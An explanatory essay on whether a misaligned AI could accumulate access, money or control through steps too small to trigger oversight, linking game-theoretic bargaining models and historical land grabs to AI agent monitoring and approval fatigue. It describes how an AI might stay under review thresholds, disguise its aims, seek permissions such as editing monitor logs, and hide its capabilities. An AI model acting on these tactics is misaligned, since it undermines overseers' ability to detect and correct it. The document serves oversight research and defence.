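# Could a misaligned AI pursue its goals through steps each too small to trigger oversight?

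## What does it mean to pursue a goal in steps too small to trigger oversight?

Salami tactics achieve a large gain through a series of small ones, each too limited to provoke a serious response. The name comes from Hungarian politics in the 1940s. During the Cold War, writers on military strategy used it to describe how a state can gain ground without setting off a war. An AI system may be able to use the same tactics. A company that lets an AI act on its behalf usually limits what it can do in a single action. The AI could stay within each limit and still gain far more access, money or influence than anyone at the company intended.

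The concern is mainly about misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers or operators did not intend. This can happen without malice, because developers train a system by rewarding behaviour that scores well, and the system can learn a different goal from the one they had in mind. Access, money and computing power help with a very wide range of goals, so a misaligned system might seek them whatever its final goal is. Preventing this is the job of the overseer, meaning the people and systems that watch an AI and can correct, restrict or stop it.

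### How companies oversee AI agents

An AI agent has many more ways to accumulate things than a chatbot that only answers questions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines an agent as a large language model (the technology behind chatbots) combined with ordinary software that lets the model use external tools. With the right tools, an agent can read and send email, edit files, run commands, and rent and pay for servers.

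*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes three common ways to oversee an agent. The agent can ask a person for approval before each consequential action. It can act first and show a person the result. Or it can run on its own until a risk signal appears, such as an irreversible operation or sensitive data, and then stop and ask. The risk signal in this third method is a tripwire, a preset condition that triggers an alarm, a review or a stop.

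Designers often match the type of oversight to the level of risk. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends letting an agent read low-risk data with only a log entry, and checking medium-risk operations on the server. Payments, permission changes, deletions, software deployments and messages to outsiders need fresh approval from the owner.

Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, reports that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless. But Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session a plainly dangerous command replaced one ordinary prompt. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, and the rate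 fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was making a case for replacing the prompts with the classifier, which it has since done by default on most of its plans. These limitations don't easily explain the decline within sessions, however, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

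At the companies that build the most advanced models, staff review only a small subset of what AI agents do, usually after other AI agents have done a first review, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also warns that people may struggle to verify an oversight system made up of AI.

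A monitor is a person or program that scores an AI's actions for signs of trouble. The simplest kind is a single-action check, which judges each action alone and keeps no memory of earlier ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that many safety controls focus on individual actions. Each action can look acceptable even when the whole sequence has a result nobody would have approved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that human users can sometimes exploit a similar gap, getting harmful output from a model by breaking a request into smaller steps. Claude Code does keep a running count of blocked actions, and it goes back to asking the user after three in a row or twenty in a session, but actions that pass the check don't add to the count.

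### Where the term comes from

Mátyás Rákosi led the Hungarian Communist Party when it took power after the Second World War. *How we took over Hungary* (Rákosi, 1952), a lecture he gave to party members in February 1952, explains how the party did it. In the election of November 1945, the Communists had won only 17% of the vote, against 56% for the Smallholders' Party. In March 1946, after a demonstration of more than 40,000 workers, the Smallholders gave in to a demand to expel 21 of their own deputies. More expulsions followed. The Communists called this "salami tactics" because they were cutting their rival away in slices.

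Their economic demands followed the same pattern. Rákosi said that "whenever it was possible we started by putting forward modest claims" so that opponents would not join forces. The party first asked for government control over the banks and later for nationalisation of the largest ones. In industry it began with the mines and went on to machine factories and foundries, so nationalisation took four or five phases over several years.

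Slicing was not the only reason the Communists succeeded. They took the whole state security service on the first day it existed; TIME's *Hungary Salami Tactics*, a news report on the lecture from April 1952, remarks that Rákosi insisted on "the whole sausage right at the start". Soviet troops were in the country throughout, which made resistance very dangerous. Rákosi was also describing his own victory, so his account may be self-serving. The historian Mazower (1998), in *Did Salami Tactics Really Happen?*, an extract from the book *Dark Continent*, thinks commentators later imposed the tidy story on muddled and opportunistic events. Anyone who watches an AI could make the same mistake, because a series of small gains can look like a plan in hindsight when there was none.

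The American economist Thomas Schelling brought the term "salami tactics" into the theory of deterrence. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he supposes that a child must have invented them. A child who is told not to go into the water sits on the bank with bare feet submerged, which is not yet being "in". If the parent allows that, the child stands up, and no more of the child is in the water than before. The child then wades about at the same depth, and later goes a little deeper, arguing that it averages out because of all the going back and forth. Before long the parent is calling out not to swim out of sight.

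This scene illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. Each of the child's moves is a slice, meaning one limited gain. The parent's order is a red line, a stated limit that should bring a response if crossed. But "in the water" has a gray area, a range of actions that the red line does not clearly permit or forbid, and the child stays within that range all afternoon. Schelling thought nearly all commitments have this defect: "There is some threshold below which the commitment is just not operative," and the threshold is usually unclear.

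The child also acts first and leaves the parent to react. Standing up in the shallows is a small fait accompli (French for "accomplished fact"), a change that one side makes without the other's consent, so that the other must accept it or go to the trouble of reversing it. Jackson (2016), in *Grappling with the Fait Accompli*, treats salami tactics as the gradual form of the fait accompli. The paper's classic example is North Korea's limited attacks on the alliance between South Korea and the United States, each meant to stay below the point at which the allies would retaliate. Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, also defines the term by repeated, limited faits accomplis.

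Schelling also writes about trip-wires, but he means military ones. A defender sets up a military trip-wire so that an enemy's advance triggers the response automatically, hoping that the enemy, knowing this, will never advance. A software tripwire may just notify an employee, who then has to decide what to do, and it may be invisible to the AI it guards against.

Schelling thought salami tactics could fail. The Soviet Union used them in Cuba for a long time, apparently without realising that American tolerance had a limit, and the result was the missile crisis of 1962.

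### An agent that runs the cloud accounts

Suppose a company lets an AI agent manage its cloud accounts, which include its rented computers and storage and the permissions that determine who can use them. Under a fixed limit, any request that adds less than $100 a month in spending, or gives the agent ordinary access to one more system, is logged and approved automatically. Anything larger needs an engineer's approval.

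The agent asks for $60 a month of extra storage for backups. The company sees one line in a log, with the time, the amount, the stated reason and the words "approved automatically". An engineer who happened to read it wouldn't object, and would probably be right not to.

At ten requests per working day, the thousandth arrives about five months later. Suppose that 600 of the thousand were for spending, at an average of $60 a month each, and 400 were for access. The agent's activity now costs an extra $36,000 a month, and it can reach 400 more systems. The company sees a thousand lines that all end in the same two words. No alert has gone off, and the engineers' queue has stayed empty. The cloud bill has risen, but the finance department expected that because the company is growing.

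The company does not see the agent's holdings unless somebody checks. Holdings are everything an AI has at a given moment, such as access rights, money, computing power or delegated decisions, not just what it gained in the last step. If the agent had asked in the first week for 400 systems and $36,000 a month, the engineers would have called a meeting. The company formally consented to each request, because its own rule approved it, but nobody consented to the total, which is now a fait accompli.

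An honest agent at a busy company could leave the same log, so the total is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish what the agent's goals are. Much of the difficulty in later detection comes from this. Rollback, which means undoing a gain after the fact, for example by withdrawing access or restoring an earlier state, is also difficult. Five months on, other people's work may depend on what the agent has set up. Some products make rollback harder. When Michael and Roesner tried Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, in early summer 2026, they found no way within the app to revoke a folder permission once they had granted it. New sessions started without the permission, but old ones kept it.

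In a real case at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control over the whole account. An automated check compared the request with the role and blocked it. The fixed limit can easily catch a jump that large in a single check, but the hypothetical agent never makes one.

### Three ways for a step to be too small

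"Too small to trigger oversight" can mean several things, and they are worth separating because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes a step goes unnoticed because it leaves no record, because a monitor scores its record as ordinary, or because a person looks at it and clicks "approve". Even a large step can go unnoticed this way, since Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands. In the cloud example, this would be a request with a routine label that opens something sensitive. The remedy is better detection, which can mean fuller logs and more accurate monitors, or a cumulative monitor, which adds up evidence over many actions and raises an alarm based on the total.

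A step can also be fully visible but too small to require review. In this case, the log is complete and the monitor has made no error. The company decided in advance that requests of this size need no human review, and the thousand approvals followed from that decision. Better detection wouldn't help, because nothing is hidden. The company has to change the rule, either by moving the threshold for review or by limiting totals as well as single requests.

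*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a scheme that sends every permission change and payment, however small, to the owner for approval. That would close the gap at the invented company, but it would also give engineers up to a thousand more prompts. If they are anything like Claude Code's users, they will approve nearly all of them, so the small steps that once needed no approval would now be approved without being noticed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes to treat reviewers' attention as a limited supply. A company would cap each reviewer's load, leave low-risk and reversible actions to automated policy, and slip known errors into the queue to measure whether people still catch them. This seems sensible, but no human would review the automated actions, which leaves open the question of what they add up to.

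In the remaining case, someone flags the step but nobody acts, because a response would be more trouble than the step seems to justify. Suppose an engineer notices that the agent can write to an archive it has no obvious need for. Before withdrawing the access, the engineer would have to spend half a day finding out which nightly jobs rely on it, and withdrawing it might cause an outage, all to prevent a harm that nobody can yet point to. The engineer therefore leaves the access in place. Schelling's examples are similar. People settle out of court because litigation is expensive, and no country starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over the border. The Smallholders also knew about every expulsion, because they carried them out themselves.

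An easier way to respond would have helped the engineer, such as being able to suspend the access for a day and see what broke. So would a rule, set beforehand, to remove unexplained access unless someone could justify it. Another alarm would not have helped, because the engineer already had the information.

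## Why would an overseer who sees each step let it pass?

The engineer who found that the agent could write to an archive, and left the access in place, may well have been right. If responding is likely to be worse than the loss it would prevent, a sensible overseer will accept the loss, and anyone who can predict this can take something openly. In *Salami Tactics*, the political scientist Richard Maass formalizes this reasoning in a short game-theoretic model of rival states.

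### The defender's choice

The model has two players, a taker and a defender, and two stages. In the first stage, the taker decides whether to attempt a fait accompli. If it holds back, nothing changes. If it goes ahead, the defender sees this and, in the second stage, either accepts the gain or responds. The response could be war or something milder, such as economic sanctions. Responding has a downside for the defender whether or not it works.

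| Symbol | Meaning | In the cloud example |
|---|---|---|
| Q | value to each side of leaving things as they are | the accounts before the agent's request |
| i | what the taker gains, and the defender loses, in this step | write access to one archive |
| c | the taker's cost of making the step | the effort of filing a request |
| r | the defender's cost of responding | half a day's work and the risk of an outage |
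| v | chance that a response reverses the gain | chance that the engineer can withdraw the access for good |
| x | further losses the defender expects if the gain stands | more access of the same kind |
| g | further gains the taker expects if the gain stands | whatever the access makes possible |
| u | punishment that a response inflicts on the taker | tighter limits on the agent |
| p | chance that the defender accepts | chance that the engineer leaves the access alone |

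Maass uses x with different subscripts for the quantities labeled x and g in the table. They are separate because the two sides may expect different things to happen next.

A defender that accepts loses i now and expects to lose x later, which leaves it with Q − i − x. A defender that responds pays r for certain. With probability v it recovers i and heads off x, and with probability 1 − v it loses both anyway. Accepting is therefore better when

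Q − i − x > Q − r − (1 − v)(i + x)

Q appears on both sides and cancels. Adding i + x to each side then leaves 0 > −r + v(i + x), or

**r > v(i + x)**

The right-hand side is the loss that a response would prevent on average. The defender should accept when responding would cause a greater loss, even if the defender is attentive and understands the situation.

Here are illustrative numbers for the cloud example, in units of $100. Withdrawing the archive access would cost the company $1,000 in working time and outage risk, so r = 10. The withdrawal has only an 80% chance of lasting (v = 0.8), because a job might break and force someone to restore the access. The access itself is a loss of i = 1, and the engineer expects further losses of x = 5. Withdrawing it would save 0.8 × (1 + 5) = 4.8 on average and cost 10, so the engineer leaves it in place.

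The engineer should respond if the burden of responding, r, falls far enough. At r = 4, perhaps because the engineer can now suspend access with one click, a response saves 4.8, which is more than r. The engineer should also respond if they become more worried about what comes next. At x = 15, a response saves 0.8 × 16 = 12.8, which is more than the original r of 10. Perfect rollback would not be enough on its own, because even with v = 1 the response saves only 6. With the original numbers, the engineer should accept any single loss smaller than 7.5, so the slice doesn't have to be tiny.

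### How ten sensible decisions lose more than one response would cost

If each slice is twice as large, so that i = 2, and the other numbers stay the same, a response would save 0.8 × (2 + 5) = 5.6, still well below 10. The agent makes ten such gains over several months. An engineer does this calculation each time and lets the gain stand, so the company loses 20 in total.

An engineer's response to the first one would have cost the company 10. Assume it had an 80% chance of ending the whole series and a 20% chance of achieving nothing. The expected total would then have been 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 14, which is 6 less than the company lost through ten decisions that each looked correct.

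The engineers underestimated x. At the first gain, nine more were still to come, worth 18 in total, but the engineers expected a total of 5. With x = 18, a response would have saved 16 and been well worth making.

If a response can recover only the latest slice and prevent later ones, an engineer who knew the whole plan should respond to any of the first four slices but to none after that. By the fifth, only six slices are left to save, counting that one. They are worth 12, and a response would save 9.6 of that, which is less than the 10 it takes to respond. If one response could instead take back every slice for the same 10, it would save 16 on average at any point in the series and would always be worth making.

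Real defenders do revise x as their losses add up. Maass warns that frequent and brazen gains make a taker look bent on expansion, which gives the other side a reason to resist. But somebody has to connect the gains, and ten engineers who each see one request have no reason to revise x.

### When a step is worth taking

The taker pays c whatever happens. If the defender accepts, the taker keeps i and can go on to g. If the defender responds, the taker suffers u and keeps its gains only if the response fails to reverse them. Going ahead pays when

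(1 − v(1 − p))(i + g) > c + (1 − p)u

The first bracket is the overall chance that the gain survives. If the taker is sure of getting away with it, p = 1 and the condition reduces to i + g > c, so the gain only has to be worth more than the effort. A step that is worthless in itself can meet this condition if it makes other steps possible.

Combined with the defender's condition, this gives a range of slice sizes that work. A slice has to be larger than c − g to be worth taking and smaller than r/v − x to go unanswered. Maass's five circumstances in which salami tactics appeal to a state are the five things that widen this range:

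- Responding is expensive for the defender.
- A response is unlikely to reverse the gain.
- The step is cheap for the taker.
- The defender expects few further losses.
- The taker expects large further gains.

The last two are hard to reconcile. The taker does best when it plans to take much more but the defender believes it will take nothing more, so the taker has good reason to make its aims look modest. States do this by appealing to widely shared principles, or by claiming that a patrol crossed the line by mistake or that private citizens acted on their own.

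A taker may also go ahead when it fully expects a response. With p = 0, the condition becomes (1 − v)(i + g) > c + u. If the defender has almost no chance of reversing the gain, v is close to zero, and the punishment must exceed nearly the whole value of the gain to deter the taker.

### Florida, Georgia and Crimea

Maass's main historical case is how the United States took Florida from Spain. In September 1810, after President James Madison sent an agent to stir up an uprising, rebels seized the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge. Madison annexed the district a month later. In March 1812 another of Madison's agents gathered seventy Georgians and nine Floridians, who took Amelia Island on the Atlantic coast. Mobile surrendered without a fight in 1813. In the spring of 1818 General Andrew Jackson marched in with more than 1,000 men, under orders to deal with the Seminoles, and took every remaining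 Spanish fort except St. Augustine. Spain ceded Florida the following year.

Spain knew about all of this but let it happen because r was enormous. Rebellions were already breaking up its empire in South America, and Spanish leaders thought a war with the United States would destroy what was left of it. The chance of reversal was also small, because Spain held Florida with a few poorly defended forts and the other European powers refused to help. The Americans spent little because they relied mostly on local rebels and frontier militias.

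They also used Spain's fear of further losses. Madison and the next president, James Monroe, blamed the incursions on people acting without orders. American negotiators offered a firm border with Spanish Mexico, which became what Spain most wanted from the talks. The United States also agreed to pay up to $5 million of private claims against Spain, so the last step was partly a bargain. But six years after the treaty, John Quincy Adams, who had negotiated it, told the American envoy in Mexico to ask about moving the border, and by mid-century the United States had annexed everything from Texas to California.

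In the modern case, the taker is Russia. Maass treats the United States as the defender because it was competing with Russia for influence in Eastern Europe. Russia split Abkhazia and South Ossetia from Georgia in a five-day war in 2008. The United States flew a Georgian brigade home from Iraq and sent humanitarian aid, but did nothing more. Afterwards, the occupying troops became known locally for moving the border fences outward at night.

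Russia's 2014 seizure of Crimea from Ukraine is closer to the version of the model in which the taker expects a response. Soldiers in unmarked uniforms quickly took over the parliament, the airports and the military bases. *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* (2022), by the US Army officer Brandon Colas, reports that Ukraine lost about 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and nearly all of its navy, with a single Ukrainian casualty. President Obama ruled out a military response, saying "We don't need a war." Russia could still be fairly sure of economic sanctions. These could not return Crimea to Ukraine, but they hurt Russia, and by the end of 2015 its prime minister put their cost at more than $100 billion. Maass thinks President Putin probably expected them to cost less, because the oil price had not yet collapsed, and judged Crimea worth that cost.

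In February 2022, shortly after Maass's article came out, Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine. The invasion suggests that Western governments' estimate of x in 2014 was too low. It doesn't prove that a tougher response in 2014 would have been right, since that response might have brought on a worse war sooner.

These two cases show that the model can describe real events, but not that it can predict them. Maass chose them because they fit the model closely, and did not look at states that could have used salami tactics but held back. Someone who already knows the outcome can usually find a high r and a low v in the events that led to it.

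### How often states get away with it

Counting many cases is a better guide to how common the tactic is, and the political scientist Dan Altman has spent years collecting them. His lecture slides, *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (2018), illustrate the options with an armed criminal who meets a wealthy man holding a wallet. The criminal can use brute force by shooting the man and taking the wallet, or coercion by demanding it at gunpoint. In a fait accompli, he grabs the wallet and bets that the man won't attack to get it back.

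Research on deterrence has mostly studied demands backed by threats of force. Altman's *By fait accompli, not coercion* (2017) finds that states rarely gain land that way. Between 1918 and 2016, they took territory by fait accompli 112 times, while only 13 publicly declared threats led another state to hand territory over, a ratio of nearly nine to one. The true ratio may be somewhat lower, because the count leaves out threats that governments made in private. The ratio also counts only successes, so it doesn't show how likely either method is to succeed.

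The tactic has also become more typical of conquest. Before 1945, states that wanted land often started a war and then occupied a large area. Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) finds that they now more often seize a small region and then try to avoid a war. Colas, drawing on Altman's research, counts 65 of these limited seizures since 1945 and only four attempts to absorb a whole country by force.

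Whether a seizure leads to war depends a great deal on what the state seizes. Altman counts 36 seizures of islands since 1918, and only one led to war. In the last hundred years, no outside country has fired a shot to defend the victim of an island seizure. Islands are probably the easiest territory to seize, though, because many are remote and have few people. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman: Taking Territory* (2026), which announces Altman's new book on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, reports that miscalculated faits accomplis set off many of the wars since 1945. The two findings are compatible because wars between states have been rare enough that seizures could cause many of them even if most seizures don't lead to war.

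States also choose their targets, which makes the tactic look safer than it is. The 2020 article finds that they have increasingly targeted places with a small population and no garrison, where the risk of war is lower. The low rate of war for islands therefore partly reflects this choice of targets, and a state that seized places at random would do worse. Colas also concludes from Altman's research that a vigorous military response during a seizure is often enough to make it fail. In the model's terms, v is high at the start and drops once the taker has established a position.

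The one island seizure that led to war was Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, in April 1982. In 1976 Argentina had set up a small base on Southern Thule, an uninhabited island that Britain also claimed, and Britain had protested but left it there. The Falklands had fewer than 2,000 inhabitants and lay about 8,000 miles from Britain, so Argentina's military government had some reason to expect no more than another protest. Instead, Britain sent a fleet and retook the islands in a ten-week war that killed about 900 people. It then removed the base on Southern Thule as well.

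On a narrow accounting, Britain should have accepted the loss, since the islands were worth little and r was huge. To make the model fit, i and x have to include things like national honour, the wishes of the islanders and the fear of looking weak elsewhere. That is reasonable, but nobody, including the taker, can observe those values in advance. Maass acknowledges that every quantity in the model is the taker's own estimate, so the defender's reaction may surprise the taker if the defender sees the stakes differently. Whether a slice is too small to provoke a response depends on the defender's view of it, and the taker has to guess where the limit is.

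Takers may not be weighing gains against losses in this way. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the value of the land explains few of the seizures since 1945. Actors more often seize territory to be seen seizing it, frequently for the sake of a military officer's career. *Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means*, a dissertation that includes the Falklands among its cases, finds that governments take riskier land grabs when they are poorly informed and in serious danger of being overthrown. Argentina's government was deeply unpopular when it seized the Falklands in 1982. Some of the failures in the record may therefore come from motives that the model leaves out, and a more calculating taker might fail less often.

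All of this evidence is about land, which is easy to see and count. Both sides in a border dispute usually know who holds a given island, but a company may not know what its software can access. The model's assumption that the defender has noticed the gain is therefore more plausible for states than for overseers of AI.

The model also covers only a single round, and x and g include everything that might happen afterwards. In a real series, each slice can change the conditions for the next. Every fort that Spain lost in Florida left it with fewer places from which to retake the others, so r rose and v fell as the Americans took more. By the end of 1818, Adams could warn the Spanish negotiator that without a quick agreement, Spain would soon have none of Florida left to cede.

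## When do small gains add up to control, and when do they stop?

Spain lost Florida piece by piece until it had almost nothing left there. In theory, a series of small gains can also stall halfway, or even reverse. Maass's one-round model can't explain the difference. The political scientist James Fearon follows the series round by round in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996). In his model, two states divide a territory, and the land a state holds now affects its chance of winning a later war.

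### How the model works

The taker holds a share x of the territory, between 0 and 1, and the defender holds the rest. In each round the taker claims a new share. If the defender accepts, both sides enjoy their shares for that round and the next round begins. If the defender fights, the winner keeps the whole territory for good, and each side pays a cost c. The taker wins with probability p(x), which depends on the share it held before its latest claim, since it has had no time to turn the new land into strength. (The letters don't mean what they meant in Maass's model.)

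The discount factor d measures patience. At d = 0.9, a benefit loses a tenth of its value with every round of delay, so holding the whole territory forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10.

For an AI, the territory might be all the systems and decisions that a company could hand over to software. A fight would be an all-out attempt to shut the AI down and take back everything it holds, and p(x) would be the chance that the attempt fails.

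Suppose the taker held x and now claims y. If the defender fights, it can expect

(1 − p(x)) / (1 − d) − c

If it accepts, it gets 1 − y in this round and enters the next one weaker. It can still fight then, at worse odds, and the taker will leave it nothing better than that. Accepting is therefore worth

(1 − y) + d × [(1 − p(y)) / (1 − d) − c]

The taker claims as much as it can get without a fight, which is the share that makes these two amounts equal. Setting them equal and simplifying gives

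**(1 − d)y + d × p(y) = p(x) + c(1 − d)²**

Fearon proves that the two sides never fight if p is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in holdings never causes a sudden change in the odds of winning. The proof also assumes that the taker can cut slices as thin as it likes and that neither side enjoys risk. The defender yields even though it knows the taker's aims and strength and foresees every later claim.

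Giving up the territory gradually can be worth as much to the defender as fighting. Suppose that the taker's chance of winning equals its share, so p(x) = x, and that it starts at 0.10 with c = 1 and d = 0.9. A fight now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 to the defender. Giving up the territory in slices of 0.01 is also worth 8, even though the defender ends with nothing, because most of the loss comes much later. A loss in fifty rounds counts for about half a percent of the same loss today.

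Foresight makes the defender more stubborn. If land had no effect on military strength, the taker could claim an extra c(1 − d) = 0.10 in the first round and would then stop. Because land does affect strength, the taker gains only c(1 − d)² = 0.01 per round, so it needs ten rounds to gain the same 0.10, but it then keeps going. Greater patience slows the taker further. At d = 0.99, each gain shrinks to 0.0001 and the process takes about 9,000 rounds, but the result is the same.

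### Three relationships between holdings and power

With c = 1 and d = 0.9, the equation becomes 0.1y + 0.9p(y) = p(x) + 0.01. The taker gains ground when x is below p(x) + 0.1, loses ground when x is above it, and stays put when the two are equal. This happens because the defender compares its share, 1 − x, with the average it would get per round from a fight, 1 − p(x) − 0.1. If its share is larger, the defender can give up a little and still be better off than if it fought, but if its share is smaller, it can credibly threaten to fight, and the taker has to give something back.

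The table shows the taker's share over time for three versions of p(x), the last of them from two starting points.

| Round | p(x) = x | p(x) = 0.25 + 0.5x | p(x) = 2x − 0.5, starting at 0.42 | p(x) = 2x − 0.5, starting at 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

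When p(x) = x, every slice is 0.01, and the taker has everything after 90 rounds. The defender may surrender before then. After 80 rounds it has a tenth of the territory left and a fight is worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0, so it may as well give up the rest at once.

When p(x) = 0.25 + 0.5x for every share x between 0 and 1, excluding the endpoints, extra land adds little strength, and even a small side has a fair chance of winning a fight. International relations scholars call this defence dominance. Each new share is 0.0636 plus 0.909 times the old one, so the share converges to 0.70. The defender then holds 0.30 and would win a fight 40% of the time. Fighting is worth 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 per round to the defender, which equals what it already holds, so it refuses to give up any more.

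If a taker with a share x of the land wins a fight with probability p(x) = 2x − 0.5, small gains in land bring large gains in strength, which is called offence dominance. The formula applies to shares between 0.25 and 0.75; the taker is certain to lose a fight below that range and certain to win above it. Each round, the taker's new share is 1.0526 times its old one minus 0.0211, which makes 0.40 a tipping point. A taker that starts at 0.42 has everything in under 60 rounds, while one that starts at 0.38 keeps losing land until it reaches 0.10. It stays there because the other side would lose as much by removing it as the remaining tenth is worth.

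The early rounds are a poor guide to the outcome. After ten rounds, the taker that will stop at 0.70 already holds 0.47, while the one that started at 0.42 and will end up with everything has only reached 0.43. An overseer who watched only the pace of the gains would worry about the taker that stops at 0.70.

In Fearon's model the taker makes all the claims and the defender can only accept or fight. The broad patterns under defence dominance and offence dominance hold under almost any other bargaining procedure, as long as either side can start a fight in any round and the shares move steadily in one direction. But the defender's slow loss of everything when p(x) = x depends on the taker setting the terms. In that case neither side would ever rather fight than keep its present share, so whichever side sets the terms can advance, and a defender who did so could gradually take the other side's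 share.

### Gains that come in lumps or bring a sudden advantage

The peaceful result depends on the taker being able to take very small amounts of land at a time. Suppose again that p(x) = x and the taker starts at 0.10, but that it can only take land in lumps of 0.05. A fight is still worth 8 to the defender, while yielding the first lump is worth 0.85 + 0.9 × 7.5 = 7.6, so the defender would fight. The taker's chance of winning is too small to justify a war, so the taker stays at 0.10. Lumps can therefore keep the division of land as it is, but they can also cause a war if the taker would rather fight than keep what it has.

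Computer security generally favours narrow permissions that an administrator can grant one at a time. These limit the damage from any single grant, but they also let a misaligned AI request access in very small steps. Reviewing small requests in batches would partly offset this, because the administrator would be deciding on more access at once.

A sudden jump in p(x) has a similar effect. Suppose the taker holds 0.30 and would win a fight 45% of the time, but any further gain includes a mountain pass that raises its chance to 75%. A fight now is worth 3.5 to the taker and 4.5 to the defender. Keeping 0.30 forever is worth only 3 to the taker, so it will fight unless it gets more. If the defender gives up any more, it gets about 0.7 in this round and then faces a fight worth 1.5 to it. That totals 0.7 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.05, less than the 4.5 from fighting now, so the defender prefers to fight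 now.

Both sides would be better off with a permanent split that gave the taker anything between 0.35 and 0.55. But every such split gives the taker the pass, and it can't credibly promise not to use the pass to demand more. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem*, published a decade after Fearon's paper, showed that the same mechanism explains several kinds of war, including preventive attacks on a rising rival. Fighting is certain if power shifts within one round by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. In the example, each side would lose 1, for a total of 2. The pass raises the value of a fight to the taker from 3.5 to 6.5, which is 5.85 after one round's discount. That increase of 2.35 is more than 2, so they fight.

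Powell argues that disputes over things that can't be divided are also a commitment problem. Two states that can't divide an island could toss a coin for it, weighted to match each side's odds of winning a war, and avoid the destruction. They don't because the loser could refuse to accept the result.

With an AI, most new permissions would probably change p(x) very little, but a few could make it jump, as the mountain pass does. Examples are the right to approve its own requests or to edit the logs that a monitor reads. An overseer should be willing to give up a lot to refuse these, however small they look. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, a philosophy paper that applies bargaining theory to AI with roughly human-level power, treats the off-switch this way. An AI that lets people keep an off-switch gives up power, which makes a compromise unusually hard. Goldstein also worries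 about abilities that appear suddenly as developers train larger models. Such an ability would count as a jump only if it helped the AI resist correction, which a sudden improvement on a test may not do.

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models the problem over two periods. People can halt the move to a more capable and independent AI, and they do so if they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off. Sometimes halting leaves both sides worse off than a later bargain could have, because the AI cannot credibly promise to keep that bargain. Any mechanism that enforced the promise would have to bind an AI that may one day outthink its enforcer. Mohseni therefore recommends building such mechanisms while people can still halt the move.

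### What an overseer should watch

These models suggest ranking an AI's gains by how much each one weakens the overseer's power to correct it. In the cloud example, 400 permissions to read files might leave that power intact, while permission to change who can log in might greatly reduce it. If the company can reliably shut the agent down no matter what it holds, p(x) stays at zero and the agent's holdings settle at 0.10, which the company tolerates because removing them isn't worth the trouble. The danger starts where further holdings raise p(x) steeply.

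The AI's starting share also matters, but only under some conditions. When p(x) = 0.25 + 0.5x, the taker ends at 0.70 whether it starts at 0.10 or 0.90. When p(x) = 2x − 0.5, a difference of 0.04 at the start determines who ends up in control. A company that gives an AI broad authority on its first day could therefore put it past a tipping point before it has taken anything for itself. A cap on the AI's holdings would help only if the company set it below that point.

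Making it easier to respond helps in both conditions. If c falls from 1 to 0.5, the resting point moves from 0.70 to 0.60, and the tipping point moves from 0.40 to 0.45. An AI that started at 0.42 would then lose ground instead of gaining it. These figures only illustrate how the model behaves, since p(x) for a real AI is unknown.

Mohseni finds a different tipping point when AIs monitor one another. In the model, AI variants that keep more resources spread faster, so misaligned variants have an advantage over aligned ones, which leave some resources to people. Monitors can cancel this advantage by catching misaligned variants and taking resources from them. But if the monitors come from the same population, they catch fewer as misalignment spreads. If aligned variants leave 20% of resources to people, fully aligned monitors would catch half of the misaligned variants, and each one caught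 loses 80% of what it has, the expected penalty with fully aligned monitors is 40%, twice the advantage. Misaligned variants then die out if they start as less than half of the population and take over if they start as more than half. Mohseni proposes drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

### Complete information is the most doubtful assumption

In Fearon's model, the defender knows exactly how much the taker holds, what it wants and how a fight would probably end. An overseer of AI may know none of this, and p(x), the odds in a fight, would be especially hard to estimate. Goldstein notes that test scores don't translate into odds of winning a conflict, that AI systems can behave unpredictably in new situations, and that there are no past conflicts of this kind to learn from.

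A capable AI may also have a reason to hide its capability. Mohseni considers overseers who would halt any AI they knew was highly capable. In the model's equilibrium, all highly capable AIs hide their capability if they are not too common and the drawbacks of hiding are small enough. This includes aligned AIs that value continuing to operate, so concealment isn't evidence of misalignment. A rule that halts AIs on capability alone would make p(x) hardest to observe when the overseer most needs to know it.

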